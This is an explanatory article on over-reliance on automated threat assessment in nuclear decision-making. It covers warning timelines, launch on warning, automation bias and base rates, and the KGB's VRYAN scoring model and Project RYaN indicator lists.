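# Over-Reliance on Automated Threat Assessment in Nuclear Decision-Making

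## How states judge whether a nuclear attack is coming

Automated threat assessment is the use of computers to help judge whether another state is preparing a nuclear attack or has launched one. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each needs a way to tell whether an attack is coming, and since the 1970s some have used software for part of that work. Over-reliance means trusting the software more than its tested accuracy justifies.

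Missiles leave little time to correct a mistake. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and persistent critic of fast launch procedures, wrote in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that missiles would take 30 minutes to reach American territory from the opposite side of the planet and 15 minutes from a submarine closer in. Within those minutes, a state has to warn and order its nuclear forces through its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of sensors, links, people and procedures. By some estimates, the American version contains more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (2025).

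### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is a judgement, made over days to years, that an adversary may be preparing to attack. It is based on indicators, observable events that might be signs of preparation, such as nuclear forces dispersing from their bases or units going on alert. Intelligence agencies gather and interpret these indicators and report their conclusions to heads of government and senior commanders, who have time to argue and ask for more evidence.

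Tactical warning is sensor evidence that an adversary has launched missiles, and it arrives minutes before impact. Military operators see it first. In the United States it then goes to the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commanders of the forces, and to the Canadian government and a British operations centre. This list comes from a 2011 instruction issued by US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces. Hayes (2026) obtained the instruction and examined it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*.

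Official usage is looser than this. The instruction defines strategic warning as notice that hostilities may be imminent, arriving "minutes, hours, days, or longer" beforehand. Hayes observes that this definition combines two different ideas. Saltini and her co-authors also count the detection of a launch as strategic warning. Most writers on nuclear strategy rightly keep the terms separate, because a satellite can see the hot plume of a launch, but somebody has to interpret a state's behaviour to detect an intention to launch next month.

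American planners attached a different response to each kind of warning. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records, says commanders in the 1950s wanted the option to strike first if strategic warning showed that a Soviet attack was near. The first integrated nuclear war plan, which President Eisenhower approved in 1960, included that option. After a briefing on how many Americans a Soviet reply would kill, President Kennedy said that pre-emption was "not possible for us", but the option stayed in the plans. A wrong strategic judgement can therefore start a war even when no sensors have detected an attack.

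Governments have not always given the slow kind of warning steady attention. During the Cold War, watch teams in Washington tracked the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day so that they would notice any change. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) write that this practice has declined. They wanted it restored, mainly because an early judgement leaves more time later.

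### From the sensor to the president

The STRATCOM instruction divides tactical warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from background noise such as solar glare or the aurora. Discrimination means using the event's location and direction to work out whether it threatens anyone the United States cares about. Notification means passing the result to command centres. Operators can tune each task to miss fewer events or to produce fewer mistaken reports, but the instruction says the potential for mistaken reports "can never be eliminated".

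*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs the whole sequence for a Russian attack with land-based missiles. The table refers to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack on North America.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the rocket plumes and send the data to warning teams |
| 4 | Teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report their confidence in the threat (none, medium or high) and brief their commanders |
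| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat and the options for response |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his or her identity with a code; the Pentagon sends the order to the crews |
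| 20–27 | Crews check the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. The table allows seven minutes. In the 2018 article, Blair wrote of six minutes or less, after a briefing that might last only 30 seconds. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two to three minutes at best. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, gives a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes, but it subtracts only the time needed to launch, so the warning crews, the commanders and the president would all have to share what remains. If missiles from a nearby submarine took 15 minutes to arrive, the president would have to decide by minute five, before the briefing has begun, because in Blair's sequence ten minutes pass between the president's order and the end of the salvo.

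Several checks are meant to prevent a faulty sensor from triggering a launch. The main American check, dual phenomenology, requires two independent sources that work on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and radar, to register the attack before officers assess it as real. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only after both have done so. In Blair's timeline, however, staff are already calling the president when only the satellites have detected anything. The two accounts are consistent if the first call only opens the conference and the radars confirm or rule out the threat while it is running. Blair wrote that the procedure now has to start earlier, on less certain evidence, to give the president more time.

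Chambers and colleagues think such timelines are misleading. They argue that a president can always decline to act and keep gathering information, and that in most plausible crises officials would move back and forth between assessing the situation and working out options, over hours or days. Blair had argued in 2018 that a decision to retaliate could in theory take days or weeks, but that the procedure is designed to produce one in minutes and puts pressure on the president to make it, which officers call "jamming" the president. He quoted Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that in practice the system drove the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Butler was describing the Cold War, however, and Chambers and colleagues report that trainers have since made the conferences more conversational and spent less time rehearsing for an all-out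 attack.

### Launch on warning

The minutes matter so much because of launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack and before it lands. "Launch under attack" usually means the same thing. Launching early keeps missiles from being destroyed in their silos. The enemy knows where the silos are, whereas submarines on patrol are very hard to find and bombers can take off. The prospect of an early launch may also deter an attack, since an enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less to gain. The drawback is that missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled after launch.

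Officials have disagreed about launch on warning since it became possible. Radars deployed in the early 1960s gave about fifteen minutes' warning, and satellites extended that in the early 1970s. By one account in the National Security Archive collection, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, told a general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived. In 1979 William Odom, a White House aide, argued for cancelling the option because the warning systems were "just not good enough", but the United States kept it. Under a later directive from President Reagan, the United States would not rely irrevocably on the option but would deliberately leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would use it.

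Historians have far fewer documents on Moscow's policy, but Blair argued that launch on warning became central to it as Soviet sensors improved. Vladimir Putin's statements in 2018 also suggest a launch-on-warning policy. China is moving toward one. According to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes.

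Launch on warning makes both false alarms and missed attacks more dangerous. A state that plans to absorb the first strike before retaliating can wait out a false alarm, because within half an hour it will be clear that no warheads have arrived. A state that launches on warning acts before then. A missed attack also does it more harm, because its silo missiles survive only if the warning comes in time to launch them. Chambers and colleagues describe the same two dangers for a president, who may strike on false or incomplete information, or may hold back for lack of time or confidence when a strike would have limited the damage.

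Chambers and his colleagues consider a massive launch when no attack is under way extremely unlikely, and point out that people caught every past false missile warning before it reached a presidential decision. Blair considered the risk significant. The record supports Chambers and his colleagues, but it includes no alarm during a war between nuclear powers, which is when they expect the worst misjudgements.

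### What a computer can do, and how people over-rely on it

Software already works at several points in this chain. To detect launches, programs turn satellite and radar data into missile tracks, calculate where the warheads will fall and match the tracks against intelligence databases. Software also helps carry out orders, and American systems can compose the authenticated launch message at machine speed once a president has decided. The Soviet Perimeter system, designed to pass on the order to retaliate if an attack had killed the leadership, automated much more of this work, but executing retaliation is a different task from judging what an enemy intends.

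Assessing an adversary's intentions is a third kind of work, and the one where over-reliance is hardest to notice. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) distinguishes detecting a launch, which AI may do very well, from deciding whether the launch is a genuine threat, which takes political and military context that the software may lack. Assessment can also begin long before any launch. The KGB's VRYAN model, a strategic warning tool, scored Soviet power against American power to warn of a first strike. Programs like it are decision-support systems, which analyse information or recommend actions but leave the decision to a person. That safeguard is weaker if the person has no independent grounds for disagreeing with the output.

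Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without checking it enough. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on the regulation of nuclear power plants, describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output despite contrary evidence. A duty officer commits this error by reporting an attack because the screen shows one, even though the radars show nothing. So does a government that mobilises because a computed index has crossed a threshold. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt.

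The absence of a warning is evidence only against attacks the system can detect. According to Blair's timeline, stealthy Russian cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets. An officer who took a quiet warning screen as proof that no such missiles were in the air would be relying on the system to detect something it probably can't.

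People can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is right. In a warning centre, this could mean dismissing a true alarm. Experimenters have measured both tendencies, mostly outside the military. Most research on automation bias concerns quick decisions, such as those made in a cockpit, whereas strategic warning is slow work in which analysts may have months to think. Stein argues that slow work has its own hazards, because reviewers grow used to a tool that is usually right, lose practice in doing the analysis by hand, and assume that a colleague has checked.

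### How the same alarm can mean different things

Once an alarm sounds, how likely is it that an attack is under way? The answer depends on the detector and also on the prior probability, which is how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the two:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{attack}) \cdot P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{attack}) \cdot P(\text{attack}) + P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no attack}) \cdot P(\text{no attack})}$$

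Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 quiet day in 1,000. Relations are calm, and the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. Over ten million such days, there would be attacks on 1,000, and the detector would catch 990 of them. It would also give 9,999 false alarms on the other 9,999,000 days. Of the 10,989 alarms, 990 would be real, so an alarm would mean about a 9% chance of attack.

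The same detector could also be used in a severe crisis, when leaders put the chance of attack that day at 1 in 100. Ten million such days would include 100,000 attacks, and the detector would raise 99,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. An alarm would then mean about a 91% chance of attack. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from a strategic assessment made before the alarm.

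American procedure allows for this reasoning without the arithmetic. According to Chambers and colleagues, analysts who receive warning data consider the international situation when they assess whether the data are accurate. This is a sensible safeguard when their view of the situation is sound. But if a bad model or a frightened intelligence service has exaggerated the danger, considering it makes a false alarm more believable.

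How probable an attack must be before anyone acts depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed attack would do. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who updates prior probabilities as signals come in and must choose between alerting a leader and waiting to learn more. The United States sets different standards for different threats. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, the STRATCOM instruction that Hayes studied allows more false reports in exchange for speed, since the usual response is to take cover. For an attack on North America, it requires "unambiguous" warning, a standard that Hayes thinks real information seldom meets.

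Suppose the invented example includes a second sensor, as accurate as the first and with wholly independent errors. If both sensors raise the alarm, the chance of attack is about 99.0% in the calm case and 99.99% in the crisis. If launching by mistake would be a thousand times worse than failing to launch under a real attack, launching makes sense only when the chance of attack exceeds about 99.9%. The government should therefore launch in the crisis but not in the calm case, even though the sensor evidence is the same. Assuming full independence is also optimistic, because a fault in the computers that combine the two streams of data can corrupt both.

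### Why nobody can measure the accuracy directly

A real warning centre could estimate the example's 1-in-1,000 false-alarm rate by counting its false alarms. The 99% detection rate is harder to estimate. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so there are no real cases to measure it on. The rockets that countries fire all the time are a good substitute for testing whether a detector can spot a launch. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at the American base that runs the warning satellites. But a real attack might come during a conventional war that had already damaged the sensors, and they might then miss launches they would catch in peacetime.

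No such substitute exists when judging intentions. A program that had printed "no attack" every day since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, would have been right every time but useless. A program that had reported grave danger for a whole year could not be proved wrong, because a real danger can pass without an attack. Decades without a nuclear attack also leave the yearly risk uncertain. If the risk had been a constant 1% a year, the chance of 77 years without an attack would have been about 46%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 93%. The record is compatible with both, but a tenfold difference in the prior probability of attack can change how an alarm should be interpreted.

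Modern AI faces the same difficulty because machine-learning systems learn from examples. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, report widespread concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to train on. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that each crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the states in it, and that peacetime data differ from crisis data. A system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one.

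Developers can check whether a program's inputs are correct, whether small changes in them greatly change the result, and whether it gives sensible answers about past crises that ended without war. None of these checks shows how often its warnings of attack are right. If over-reliance means trusting a program beyond its tested accuracy, then its record justifies very little trust in its estimates of an enemy's intentions.

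## The KGB computer model that scored the danger of an American attack

The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, used a computer model called VRYAN to warn of an American first strike. The name came from the Russian initials for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The model compared Soviet and American power and expressed the result as one number. The KGB developed it in the mid-1970s and put it into operation in 1979. By 1984 the number was close to a level that the program's experts considered critical.

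Most of the public detail about the model comes from four pages of *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Board wanted to know whether Soviet leaders had really feared an attack in the early 1980s. It read hundreds of documents, interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, and recommended interviewing Soviet bloc officials next. The US government released the review in October 2015 with many passages blacked out.

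The Board used the name "VRYAN" both for the computer model, which compared the strength of two countries, and for a worldwide KGB effort to collect signs of a coming surprise attack, such as unusual activity at military bases. Historians usually call the collection effort Project RYaN.

### How the model produced a score

In the late 1970s the KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the committee of party leaders that ruled the Soviet Union, that it could not assess the strategic balance without a computer model. The Politburo approved the idea. The Board thought Western technical advances and increasingly complicated relations with the United States had made the balance harder to judge by older methods.

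The model measured the correlation of forces, the Soviet term for the overall balance of military, economic and political power between two sides. In *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study published by the CIA, Fischer (1997) cites the political scientist Vernon Aspaturian, who explained that Soviet writers thought social and historical processes determined the correlation and governments could change it only slightly. In the 1970s, Marxist theorists were confident that it was moving in their favour and would continue to do so.

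Military and economic specialists built a database of 40,000 elements, each weighted by importance. The Board never saw the list but heard that the specialists had chosen factors the Soviets considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, with help from prominent economists and military experts elsewhere in the government. The State Planning Committee, which ran the planned economy, supplied classified figures on the state budget, the labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves. The software constantly re-evaluated the data, so the staff could produce a score at any time. Reports reportedly went to the Politburo once a month.

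The scale ran as follows:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | The combined economic, military and political power of the United States, fixed by definition |
| 70 | A desirable margin for the Soviet Union |
| 60 | The Soviet Union is safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet score by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical: below this, the Soviet Union is dangerously inferior |

Some KGB officials at first expected the score to rise as Soviet technology improved, but it fell. The Board gives no figure for any year before 1984, so the speed of the fall is unknown, though the decline was apparently clear early on. Fischer writes that in early 1981 the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate used a computer program to estimate world trends and concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. He does not name the program, but he says it was developed several years earlier, which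 fits VRYAN.

This was a sound judgement about power. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, came to a similar view without a model. *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations*, Fischer's earlier article for CIA staff, recounts a conversation between Ogarkov and an American journalist about President Reagan's planned missile shield. Ogarkov said that modern military power depended on computers, that American children played with them, and that his own ministry did not have one in every office. He doubted that the Soviet Union, which dissolved within eight years, could catch up without an economic revolution.

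### From measuring power to reporting danger

KGB analysts treated losing a long competition with the United States as a sign of danger, even though a country can be losing without being about to suffer a nuclear attack. They assumed that the United States might be inclined to launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. American intelligence analysts described this assumption in a secret 1988 estimate, and added that it reflected a widespread Soviet belief that such superiority was "inherently unstable".

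The program therefore calculated the Soviet Union's strength, and its users treated the result as a measure of the danger the country was in. The designers had decided before anyone entered data that a low score meant danger, so no score on the scale the Board describes could have meant that the United States was far stronger but had no wish to attack.

There was little historical evidence that relative power determines whether one country attacks another. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, yet the United States did not attack. Weaker states have also attacked stronger ones, as Japan did in 1941 when it attacked the United States, whose economy was much larger. A leader deciding whether to start a war considers what there is to gain, what the enemy could do in return, and what will happen if nobody attacks, all of which depend only partly on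 relative power.

The premise had some basis, because American war plans included a first-strike option that Soviet planners had to allow for. But that option depended on strategic warning of a Soviet attack, and a fall in Soviet economic output would not have triggered it.

The premise may have come from the Soviet Union's own military thinking. In May 1984 American analysts, who mostly dismissed the Soviet fear as propaganda, conceded that Moscow might be projecting its own ideas about surprise and striking first onto Washington. Americans also projected their own thinking onto the Soviets. According to the National Security Archive (2013), the Pentagon and CIA admitted in a joint assessment in November 1983 that they had made an "implicit assumption" that Soviet assessments resembled their own. They also wrote that they did not know what would convince Soviet leaders that an American strike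 was imminent.

Even Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB until 1982 and then led the country, did not always accept the premise. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a study of East German secret police files by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, quotes a private conversation from 1981 in which he said the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought it wanted superiority so that it could checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting. On that view, a falling score meant a political defeat, not a missile attack. But he ended by saying that he might be wrong, and in May 1981 he told a KGB conference that an American first strike was possible. He may have exaggerated the danger to make his officers work harder, or he may have been unsure.

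Another weakness of the score as a warning was that a value such as 45 did not correspond to any particular chance of attack. Politburo members who read the monthly report had to judge the likelihood themselves, so a frightened member and a calm one could draw very different conclusions from the same score.

### Testing the design

The Second World War was a natural reference because Germany's surprise attack in 1941 nearly destroyed the Soviet Union, and the men who ran the country in 1979 had lived through it. But factors such as labour, raw materials and factories decided that war over several years, while a nuclear exchange could be over in hours. Currency reserves would matter much less to its outcome than how many warheads survived the first strike, whether the warning arrived in time, and whether anyone was still alive to give orders.

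The KGB wanted to know who would start the next war, but the factors that decided World War II explain who won it. Industrial strength, for example, helps explain why Germany and Japan lost, but it would not have predicted that they would attack.

A modeller can also learn very little from a single war about how to set the weights. Checking whether a factor matters as much as its weight implies requires many cases with known outcomes. The designers could have got more cases by dividing the war into campaigns, but these would all have come from one conflict between the same few states. They had no nuclear wars to check against. A huge number of different sets of 40,000 weights would have fit the evidence, so the specialists had to choose one by judgement.

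The choice could matter enormously. Nobody outside the KGB knows the real formula, but the simplest one would be a weighted average:

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

Here each $x$ is the Soviet score on one component, with the United States at 100, and each $w$ is the weight of that component. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union scores 80 for military power, 35 for economic power and 20 for political influence. One team of specialists thinks military power matters most and chooses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

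$$S = 0.5(80) + 0.3(35) + 0.2(20) = 54.5$$

A second team thinks that wealth and influence matter more in the long run and chooses weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4:

$$S = 0.2(80) + 0.4(35) + 0.4(20) = 38$$

The score has crossed the critical line of 40, although nothing in the world has changed. Both sets of weights are reasonable, and no experiment could show which is right. Equal weights would give exactly 45, which happens to be the score reported for 1984.

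Different weights can even make the same invented country count as safe. If the military component's weight varies and the economic and political components split the rest equally, the score stays between 40 and 60 for military weights between about 24% and 62%. A higher military weight puts the country in the "safe from attack" range, and a lower one puts it in critical danger. A committee that chose 20% or 65% would probably not have thought it was deciding whether to declare an emergency.

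Having 40,000 elements does not solve this problem, though it may make the score look more reliable. If all the elements counted equally and each was wrong by about 20 points in a random direction, the errors would almost entirely cancel. The score would typically be wrong by only 0.1 of a point, which is 20 divided by the square root of 40,000. But errors shared by many elements do not cancel. If ministries throughout the economy exaggerated their output, or if the designers overrated heavy industry, the whole score would shift. A shared error of five points would account for the entire gap between 45 and 40.

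The thresholds were also a problem. A fall from 41 to 39 is the same size as a fall from 51 to 49 and reflects the same sort of change in the world, perhaps a poor harvest or a new American weapons budget. But according to the Board, at 40 the KGB and the military leadership would have told the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The record does not show how the experts chose 40, 60 or 70. Such a threshold is useful when something really changes at that point, but nobody has shown that a state becomes much more likely to attack when its rival's power drops below two-fifths of its own.

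Because the scale fixed American power at 100, the Soviet score could also fall without any loss of Soviet strength. If Soviet power stayed at 50 units while American power grew from 100 to 125, the score would fall from 50 to 40. The United States was expanding its forces quickly in the early 1980s to deter the Soviet Union, but any increase the KGB entered would have brought the score closer to the critical line. American officials could not have taken this into account, because American intelligence did not learn about the model until the spring of 1987.

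### Why Soviet leaders may have trusted the score

The Board expected its readers to find it absurd to judge something as complex as the strategic balance with a computer model. It suspected the idea appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. A supposedly scientific program that put numbers on a confusing situation may have seemed highly credible to them, especially when they were already growing wary of a surprise attack. This is a guess about psychology, and the released text quotes no Soviet leader to support it.

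The guess is plausible, but engineering training should also have made the leaders suspicious. An engineer can trust a formula for the load on a bridge because other engineers have tested it on real bridges, including some that fell. Nobody had tested VRYAN's formula. To judge it, the leaders would have had to ask how the specialists chose the weights, and it is not known whether any did.

They had other reasons to accept the score. Official theory already treated the correlation of forces as scientific, so a machine that measured it would not have seemed strange. In November 1983 a Pentagon official received an article about a Soviet method that had "cataloged and computerized" the correlation of forces. Its author called the results "highly objective, empirically provable". The National Security Archive suggests that the article may describe a computer model that, according to a KGB defector,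 was in the Ministry of Defence. The accompanying memorandum was about the Soviet use of historical data in military analysis, so VRYAN's reliance on an old war was probably not unusual in Moscow.

The KGB had also told the Politburo that it had no other way to do the assessment. If that was true, the Politburo had no second estimate to compare with the score. The KGB itself had asked for the model, entered the data and reported the results.

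In 1981 senior specialists on the United States and on military affairs had serious reservations about some of Andropov's views, but the Board reports general agreement at KGB headquarters that the United States might strike if it became markedly stronger. Many officers thought events were heading that way. A group of technical experts reportedly persuaded Andropov that the Soviet Union would keep falling behind in economic power and science. For people who believed all this, the score would have confirmed an opinion they already had, so it is hard to call their trust in it automation bias.

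Some allies doubted Soviet computing. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, wrote after talks with the KGB in August 1984 that Soviet experience showed a danger of computer plans "not getting implemented". The KGB had told the East Germans that it was revising its plans for obtaining reliable technology. Schaefer and colleagues also find signs of software and algorithm problems that apparently nobody solved. This is only indirect evidence about the VRYAN model, because it concerns the data processing for Project RYaN. But the same service ran both, and it was short of dependable equipment five years after the model went online.

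### How pre-emption raised the stakes

A false estimate of danger does less harm if the response to it is cautious. The Soviet military could respond usefully to an early warning without firing anything. None of its long-range bombers stood ready on the runway, and only about 15 to 18% of its missile submarines were on patrol or heading out to patrol. Preparing the rest of the force could take days. If Soviet leaders believed the danger was growing, they could have dispersed the bombers and sent more submarines to sea, which would have made a surprise attack less attractive.

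Soviet doctrine also included a more dangerous response, pre-emption. Military writers consistently argued that the side that launched a mass nuclear strike first would have an overwhelming advantage. In exercises, war in Europe typically became nuclear when Soviet forces struck just before a large NATO strike that they believed was imminent. Pre-emption depends entirely on judging the enemy's intentions correctly, and the Board warned that under this doctrine a strong misperception could easily lead to a strong and ill-founded reaction.

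The review describes the model's purpose in two ways. In the detailed account, its main job was to identify situations in which Soviet weakness might tempt the United States to strike. In the summary, it was to warn when Soviet strength had declined so far that "a preemptive Soviet attack might be justified". The first is a forecast of American behaviour, and the second is advice on what the Soviet Union should do. A government without a doctrine of pre-emption could treat the forecast and the advice separately, but a government that believed in striking first would take evidence that the enemy would soon be tempted to attack as a reason to attack.

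According to the legible part of one sentence in the four pages, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40. Government reviewers blacked out the beginning of the sentence, which might have named a source, attributed the claim to a rumour, or expressed doubt about it. Without those words, the sentence is not good evidence that such a policy existed.

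The Board pointed to American computer simulations, which it described as approximating VRYAN, to assess whether a US attack on the Soviet Union at a score of 45 would have made sense. The simulations suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives. The Board therefore believed that an accurate model would have shown the Soviet Union to be highly vulnerable. But there is no reason to expect a simulation that counts surviving warheads to agree with an index that includes currency reserves and the labour pool.

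The simulations also weaken the premise that superiority would tempt Washington to strike. A quarter of 6,100 warheads is roughly 1,500, which would have been enough to destroy the United States as a functioning country. Ogarkov argued much the same in a September 1983 newspaper article, writing that a defender would always have enough nuclear weapons left to cause "unacceptable damage". He was trying to deter the Americans, so he had a reason to sound confident. If he was right, the ratio of power mattered much less than the model's thresholds implied.

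### How much the score affected decisions

The Board wrote that it is "not clear" how far VRYAN influenced the Politburo. The model was apparently not part of any military operational plan, and there was no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model's assessments. After first learning of the model, the CIA thought only that it probably existed and may have contributed to the Soviet fear of war. In the 1988 estimate, American analysts thought the model's results might have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

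A secret agreement from August 1981 comes closest to connecting the correlation of forces with a plan for war. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, met each of his Warsaw Pact allies in Crimea and had them sign a document that let Moscow order the alliance's forces to war without consulting the other members. According to the Board, the document discussed how the Soviet Union might respond to changes in the correlation of forces, and one of its scenarios was pre-empting an American surprise attack. But nothing in the released text shows that Soviet planners used the computer's score or its thresholds.

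The model also does not fully explain why the KGB went on alert in May 1981. Fischer compares the estimate its foreign intelligence directorate prepared that year to a long-range weather forecast, and says the Politburo responded as if a hurricane were coming. He thinks that "something is missing" from the explanation. A slow decline in relative power does not normally call for an urgent search for signs of attack. He suggests that Soviet leaders may also have been reacting to American aircraft and ships, which had begun probing the edges of Soviet territory that February to unsettle them.

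Sources disagree about which agency had the model. The Board placed it in the KGB. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, described a large model in the Ministry of Defence that assigned "numbers and relative weights" to military, economic and psychological factors. One of the accounts may be mistaken, or there may have been two models. Two models with different weights could have given the Politburo different scores.

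The way the fear ended suggests the score did not control Soviet policy. By early 1985 the KGB no longer took the threat of a surprise attack seriously. When a KGB officer from London raised the subject on a visit to Moscow that January, a senior friend dismissed it with a Russian swear word. Yet the last score on record, from 1984, was only five points above the critical line. In explaining the change, the Board mentions that the expected attack never came, that there were economic problems and that two of the most suspicious leaders had departed, but it does not mention any recovery in the score.

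## The watch lists of Project RYaN and how they fed Soviet fear

Project RYaN was the KGB's worldwide search for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Intelligence officers watched buildings, military bases and officials, and reported anything that matched a list of warning signs. The KGB wanted computers to analyse the reports eventually, but its East German partners still had no plan for this in 1986.

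Brezhnev and Andropov announced the project in May 1981 at a closed conference of KGB officers in Moscow, where Andropov said that the United States was preparing a surprise attack. In a speech published with the National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*, he said that the KGB's main objective was now "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. An officer who reported meaningless signs would still meet that objective as long as he did not overlook a real one.

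The conference covered more than war. According to Schaefer and colleagues, a KGB officer later told the East Germans that the new rule was to "allow no surprises", and that it applied to terrorism, the economy and even the construction industry.

KGB stations abroad, known as residencies, received their first RYaN requirements in November 1981. The work was new to most of them. Fischer cites two former East German officers who said that before the 1980s the Warsaw Pact had left this kind of warning entirely to military intelligence.

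### The telegram to London

On 17 February 1983 KGB headquarters sent a telegram to Arkadi Guk, the head of its London residency, giving the residency a "permanent operational assignment" to uncover preparations for a nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, Britain's spy in the residency, carried the telegram out of the embassy in his pocket and gave it to his British handler, according to CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky the Greatest Spy You’ve Never Heard Of*.

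Headquarters attached seven "immediate" and thirteen "prospective" tasks. Officers had to find out where British officials might shelter or evacuate to and how much blood the blood banks held. They also had to watch the leaders who would make nuclear decisions, the places where they would make them, and the heads of churches and banks. Gordievsky later published the document with the historian Christopher Andrew, but reproduced only its first page in Russian. The rest is available only in English translation. However, files from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria support Gordievsky's general account.

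Moscow explained the urgency in the telegram. It reckoned it would have about 20 minutes to react to missiles launched from the United States, but the Pershing II missiles that the Americans were about to deploy in West Germany would arrive in only four to six. Headquarters hoped that spotting preparations for an attack would give it more time to retaliate. Fischer suspects it wanted to pre-empt the attack instead, because a government that learned of one "at a very early stage" would gain most by destroying the missiles before launch. That is plausible, but early warning would also have helped Soviet commanders protect their forces without firing.

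### What was on the list

The fullest surviving list is the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which it gave to the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. It covers politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. The examples below come from this list, each paired with an ordinary event that could produce the same sign.

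| Sign of a coming attack | Another possible cause |
|---|---|
| Crews load nuclear weapons onto bombers that are not normally on alert | A large readiness exercise |
| Missile submarines leave their bases in a rush | An exercise, or a crisis with another country |
| Many official cars park at the White House | Any urgent meeting |
| Former presidents arrive in Washington | A state funeral |
| The National Archives receives word to protect important documents | A flood or fire risk |
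| A mass campaign asks people to give blood | A shortage or a natural disaster |
| Farmers slaughter livestock in large numbers | Drought or low prices |
| Large banks move assets to Switzerland | Worries about tax or currency |

The military signs were mostly sensible. A commander planning an attack would have good reason to arm more bombers and send more submarines to sea, and commanders would seldom rush to do either in peacetime. Nate Jones, who wrote part of the study by Schaefer and colleagues, thinks the complete catalogue makes the project look more rational than the shorter list Gordievsky published does. He points out that RYaN's watchers had identified the two presidential aircraft the United States had equipped for nuclear war.

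Even counting parked cars made some sense. American army training materials claim that an observer could have predicted the 1991 attack on Iraq from the number of pizzas going to the Pentagon. But a Soviet officer who counted the pizzas could have learned only that officials were working late on a crisis, not which country it concerned.

Other entries suited an older kind of war. Fischer, in his comments on the East German files, calls the framework anachronistic because states no longer needed months to mobilise armies and stockpile food. He suspects that its designers drew on Germany's invasion in 1941 and on how the Warsaw Pact itself would have prepared. Major General Lev Shapkin, the deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, saw part of the problem. Wolf's *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984) records his warning that about a third of the enemy's nuclear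 forces were always ready to fire. Washington could therefore decide to attack without triggering every sign on the list, and there might be no unusual activity at blood banks before a real war.

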